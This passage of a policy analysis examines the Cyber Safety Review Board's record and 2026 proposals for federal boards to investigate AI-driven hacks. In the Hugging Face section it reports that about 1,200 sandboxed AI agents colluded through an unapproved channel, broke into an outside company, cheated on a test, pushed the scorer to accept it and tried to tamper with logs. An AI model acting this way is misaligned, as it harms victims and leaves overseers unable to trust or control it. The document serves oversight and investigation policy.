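Garbarino also complained that the board's process for choosing cases "appears non-existent", and he cited its failure to review SolarWinds. CISA had published a list of factors in January 2024, but officials still had wide discretion. The board had defended that discretion in 2022, when it advised against stricter criteria.

Greene now thinks the order gave too little guidance. He would have the board take a case only if it:

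- concerns a specific incident, not a general issue or a hacking group;
- had, or could have had, serious and widespread effects on security and the economy;
- is not already getting enough attention from others;
- is likely to lead to tangible improvements in security;
- is no longer under way.

Greene says the Microsoft intrusion clearly qualified because the board was uniquely able to question the main participants. He considers Log4j a close call that probably qualified because the flaw was so widespread. He says Lapsus$ did not qualify, since the review covered a loose set of groups that the industry already knew well. Miller told the senators that ITI's members had similar doubts about the choice to review Lapsus$.

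Greene considers Salt Typhoon a suitable case for review if the timing is right. His last criterion implies that the board started too early, though he doesn't say so outright. He warns that reviewing an unfinished incident can distract responders and discourage companies from sharing information, which is close to what he describes at CISA in late 2024. Herr (2024), in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported a milder concern that the Log4j review came so soon after the event that it resembled incident response.

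Officials could use the rule on waiting to put off an embarrassing review indefinitely, because spies can stay in a network for a long time and it may be hard to say when they have gone. The ban on duplicating other work is also open to abuse, since DHS gave duplication as its reason for not reviewing SolarWinds. As a safeguard, the 2023 bill would have let the board open a review itself by a two-thirds vote.

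Stricter criteria would sometimes leave the board without a case. Greene thinks that is better than looking for one just to appear busy. He suggests that between reviews the board's staff could track whether anyone had carried out its recommendations, as NTSB staff do.

### Why Congress did not codify the board

Congress never passed the DHS bill, and the 2024 hearing suggests several reasons. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked why the board should be permanent. Herr replied that the board could look for root causes without having to assign fault, and could revisit older incidents whose importance became clear only later.

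Supporters of a permanent board also disagreed about its design. Wheeler wanted a new agency, whereas DHS wanted to strengthen the existing board. ITI wanted legal protection for everything companies gave the board, voluntarily or not, but the DHS bill excluded subpoenaed material from protection.

The hearing also came more than two months before the board's best work, the Microsoft report, so the senators had only the Log4j and Lapsus$ reports to judge. Wheeler summed up the two reports' advice as "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which she said the industry already knew. The committee's chair, Gary Peters, ended the hearing by promising to look at reforms and "perhaps codifying" some existing rules.

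These disagreements probably did more to stall the bill than any single objection. A year later the board's members were dismissed, and Congress no longer had a working board to make permanent. In 2026 lawmakers instead proposed successors to the board that would also investigate AI incidents.

### Australia's board

Australia created its Cyber Incident Review Board, an independent advisory body, by statute in the Cyber Security Act 2024. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, announced its members on May 1, 2026. The board has a chair and six other standing members, supported by a panel of industry experts, according to UNSW, the university where board member Debi Ashenden works.

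Like the CSRB, the Australian board makes recommendations to government and industry. It can review an incident only after the initial investigation and response are over, which is close to the rule Greene wants for the United States. It also may not assign blame, so it could not fault a company as the CSRB faulted Microsoft. But it can examine similar incidents together, so it could conduct a review like the CSRB's of Lapsus$.

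## Proposals for a board to investigate AI incidents

American lawmakers took up the idea of a review board again in 2026 because of break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers, often with little supervision. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others hacked into outside organizations over about six months. Several of the break-ins happened while the developers were testing the models.

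The CSRB had become a model for AI before most of this happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model against 30 companies and government agencies, with little human involvement. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, responded by proposing an "AI Security Review Board" modeled on the CSRB. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) points out that Anthropic noticed the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform, and that the government had no systematic way to tell whether AI had played a part in an attack. Egan and Nie wanted the board to have full-time members, dedicated funding and subpoena power, and to make its findings public. Their main evidence for copying the CSRB was its Microsoft review, after which the company said it was working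 on all 16 of the recommendations that applied to it. That shows the board could get a public commitment from a large company, but not that Microsoft kept it.

### The two bills

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on September 24, 2026. He complained that "the public is learning critical details piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their failures. The details of his bill below come from *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

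| | CSRB | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute |
| Home | DHS, with staff and money from CISA | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary |
| Members | 15, part-time, from government and industry | 5, with no more than 3 from one party |
| Appointment | DHS and CISA, without Senate confirmation | President, with Senate confirmation |
| Tenure | DHS could end memberships at any time | Five-year terms |
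| Power to compel | None | Subpoenas for witnesses |
| Triggers | Significant cyber incidents assigned by the president, DHS secretary or CISA director | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure |
| Near misses | Not a separate category | Included |

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In Markey's bill, the term covers cases in which someone narrowly averted an unauthorized hack by an AI agent. The board could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

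The board would not assign "legal fault or liability". That wording is narrower than the Australian ban on assigning blame and would probably allow a report as critical as the one on Microsoft, which did not rule on whether the company had broken the law.

Markey's design would correct several of the CSRB's weaknesses. Senate confirmation and five-year terms would make it harder for a new administration to dismiss every member in a day, as DHS did in January 2025. But a fixed term is weak protection unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal, and Johnson mentions no such limit. He also doesn't mention a duty to publish reports, without which officials could still withhold an embarrassing one, as the DHS secretary could under the CSRB's rules.

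The second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, the Democrat who had tried to force a review of SolarWinds in 2022, proposed it in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported the proposal on November 18, during a run of technology outages.

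A statute would give this board a firmer legal basis than the CSRB had. Placing it in CISA is harder to defend because, as with the CSRB, companies would be reluctant to talk to CISA and the board would have to judge its own parent agency. But CISA already has contacts at technology companies and staff who handle incidents, so the board could start work sooner than a new agency could.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. Supporters could reintroduce them, and the next House may be more receptive. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies starting in January and to impose new rules on them.

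### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI confirmed that the models included its advanced GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the incident "unprecedented" and said it would review it with Hugging Face and share its findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

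Three outside researchers also investigated, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published their results on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

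Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them coordinated the attack over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

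The investigators saw far more than the public could have, but on OpenAI's terms. The company could redact their report, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also defined the incident period as July 7 to 13, though the investigators looked at activity from June 26 onward. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access the NTSB gets and to control what it publishes.

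The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for fuller investigations of such cases. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would check whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, such as training runs that had rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

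A board with the CSRB's powers could have spent those months on the case. It could have questioned Hugging Face and the security companies as well as OpenAI, and asked other developers how they isolate their models during tests, as the CSRB asked Microsoft's competitors about signing keys. An outside researcher with six days at one company can't compare developers this way. The board could also have pressed OpenAI in writing to correct any mistakes in its public account, as the CSRB did with Microsoft.

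The break-in could have counted as a significant cyber incident, since PPD-41 defines one by its likely harm and not by who carried out the attack. But someone in government would have had to assign the case to the board, and OpenAI could have declined to answer. OpenAI had agreed in advance to a short visit from METR, so it might have cooperated with a federal board too, though it would have had less control over the board's questions and report than it had over that visit.

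Markey's board could have summoned the engineers who designed and supervised the test, whether or not OpenAI wanted them to speak. Its own specialists could have examined the technical evidence. It could also have asked whether any federal agency was responsible for overseeing such tests, which the METR researchers' study of the agents' behavior did not cover.

The Hugging Face case would have fallen less clearly within the board's remit. The bill covers hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and a private platform for sharing AI models is not obviously either. The board might have had to treat the case as a weakness in the AI supply chain, because so many developers get models from Hugging Face. If Congress takes up the bill again, it could remove the doubt by letting an incident's severity trigger a review, whoever the victim is.

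A board also has to learn that an incident has happened, and subpoena power does not ensure that it will. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency, but OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

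The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would deal with part of this problem. Companies would have to report certain incidents to DHS and keep forensic records, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office. The bill's main purpose is to make developers add a way to shut their models down immediately. But its reporting and record-keeping rules would also help an investigative board, which could otherwise arrive months later to find that the developer had changed or deleted the evidence.

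### How AI incidents differ from cyber incidents

The CSRB's three completed reviews all dealt with outsiders who exploited weaknesses in other people's systems. Hugging Face also suffered an outside intrusion, but there was no hostile intruder to identify on OpenAI's side. Johnson reports that in many of the recent cases, no human had asked the agent to hack anything. That makes prosecution difficult, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intent to access a computer without authorization.

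In this respect an AI incident can resemble an air crash more than espionage does. Investigators can concentrate on how a system failed and which decisions led to the failure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House hearing that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and set the objectives. Chilson was arguing for using existing law, but his list of decisions is also a good starting point for a no-fault inquiry.

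AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. For Log4j, the board could question many organizations, and anyone could inspect the software. In a case like Hugging Face, the developer holds most of the evidence that explains the agents' behavior, including the record of their reasoning and the details of their training. The closest precedent is Microsoft's mistaken account of the stolen key, which the board could question only because the company admitted the error. An AI board that relied on voluntary answers would depend on such admissions in most of its cases.

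Subpoenas would help only if someone within reach of American law had the records. Egan and Nie note that anyone can download open-weight models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The developer then has no logs of what a hacker did with the model, and many of the leading developers are Chinese companies that an American board could not easily compel to hand over records. In those cases investigators would have to work from the victim's systems, much as they do after an ordinary hack.

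Finding impartial experts would also be harder in AI. Wheeler told the Senate that if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, its investigators would include Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta. A handful of competing companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced AI models. Under recusal rules like the CSRB's, an employee of one leading developer would have to sit out almost every important case. Full-time members who had given up their industry jobs would avoid the worst conflicts of interest, though some would still have shares in the companies they investigated or former colleagues there.

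Finally, investigators may not be able to reproduce the behavior. Anyone with a vulnerable copy of Log4j could trigger the flaw with one line of text, but an AI model can act differently each time it gets the same task, and what 1,200 agents did together may have depended on chance messages between them. To test an explanation, a board would need the same version of the model, a close copy of the original environment and enough computing power for many attempts. Even then, failing to reproduce the behavior would not prove the explanation wrong. A board might often have to report likely causes, as air crash investigators do when the wreckage is incomplete.

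### The outages of November 2026

Another question about the bills is who should review a serious failure that was not caused by an attack. In mid-November 2026, flights stopped across the United States, Microsoft's Outlook email failed worldwide and banking services slowed down. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said CISA had found no sign of malicious activity behind the Federal Aviation Administration's halt to flights, but otherwise referred a reporter to the secretaries of homeland security and transportation. He referred a question about the failure of a National Security Agency communications system to the Defense Department.

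Andersen argued that building systems that can withstand an outage matters more than whether a hacker or a bad software update caused it. This is sensible advice for an operator restoring service but less useful for preventing the next failure, because a bad update and a stolen password require different fixes.

Establishing that an incident had no attacker can also take a long time. Egan and Nie cite Australia's first online census, which crashed within hours in 2016. Officials and the public suspected a foreign espionage campaign, but after months of investigation the cause turned out to be a poorly built system that had failed under an amateur attack. *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the director of national intelligence to strengthen defenses against AI threats. The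 senators cited AI-driven hacks and also the banking disruptions, which officials had not tied to hackers.

AI may contribute to such failures indirectly. Geller (2026) reports in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that AI tools keep finding serious flaws in software, and that businesses will struggle to upgrade old systems that were not designed for this. Hurried repairs to old systems can cause outages. Markey's board would have no clear authority over an outage like that, because his bill is about hacks by AI agents. The ROOT CAUSE Act would cover it only if its board could review failures without an attacker.

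### The case against a new board

Opponents can point out that much of what is needed to investigate AI incidents already exists. The federal government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and an AI security center at the National Security Agency. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will too from January 2027. METR and other evaluators examine models, and in the Hugging Face case they investigated an incident within weeks.

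Egan and Nie reply that neither federal center has subpoena power or specializes in investigating incidents and publishing the results. They add that the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents provides for quick notice but not deep investigation, and the same applies to the state laws. The companies decide how much access to give the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have widened that access since the summer, which weakens the complaint about brief visits, but they can still redact parts of what the evaluators publish.

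The objection has more force against the new proposals taken together. Besides the two investigative boards, a bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would have the commerce secretary set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with some members chosen by CISA's director. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross) describes a voluntary federal program for developers to report flaws in their models. That program could complement an investigative board, much as the CSRB had hoped an anonymous reporting system would. But if Congress passed several of these bills without coordinating them, DHS and the Commerce Department could separately question a company about the same event.

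Some Republicans and industry groups would rather use existing law. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri told the December hearing that he first wanted to know where current laws fell short. Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate deceptive practices by AI companies. Enforcing existing law is a reasonable way to punish misconduct, but a company that expects a penalty has good reason to say little. A board that cannot assign legal liability might get franker answers if regulators and plaintiffs could not reuse them. The 2023 DHS draft bill offered such protection for voluntary submissions, and a law for AI incidents would need a similar rule.

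An investigation could also expose secrets. A developer's training methods are commercially valuable, and a detailed account of how agents broke into a company could help others do the same. The CSRB could put sensitive material in a nonpublic annex. Australia's board must omit from its published reviews anything that could affect national security, defense or international relations, according to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026). Similar rules would address most of the risk, as long as the board and not the company decides what to withhold. The theft of model weights would be a more serious loss, so investigators would do better to examine the weights on the developer's premises than to take copies.

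Burlison also worried that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may apply to a technology that has changed completely in the meantime. Investigations are quicker, but the CSRB's review of Microsoft took more than seven months, and an AI developer may replace the model involved in that time. According to The Decoder, METR suggests reducing the delay by starting with a narrower investigation that gives the public the basic facts while the search for causes continues.
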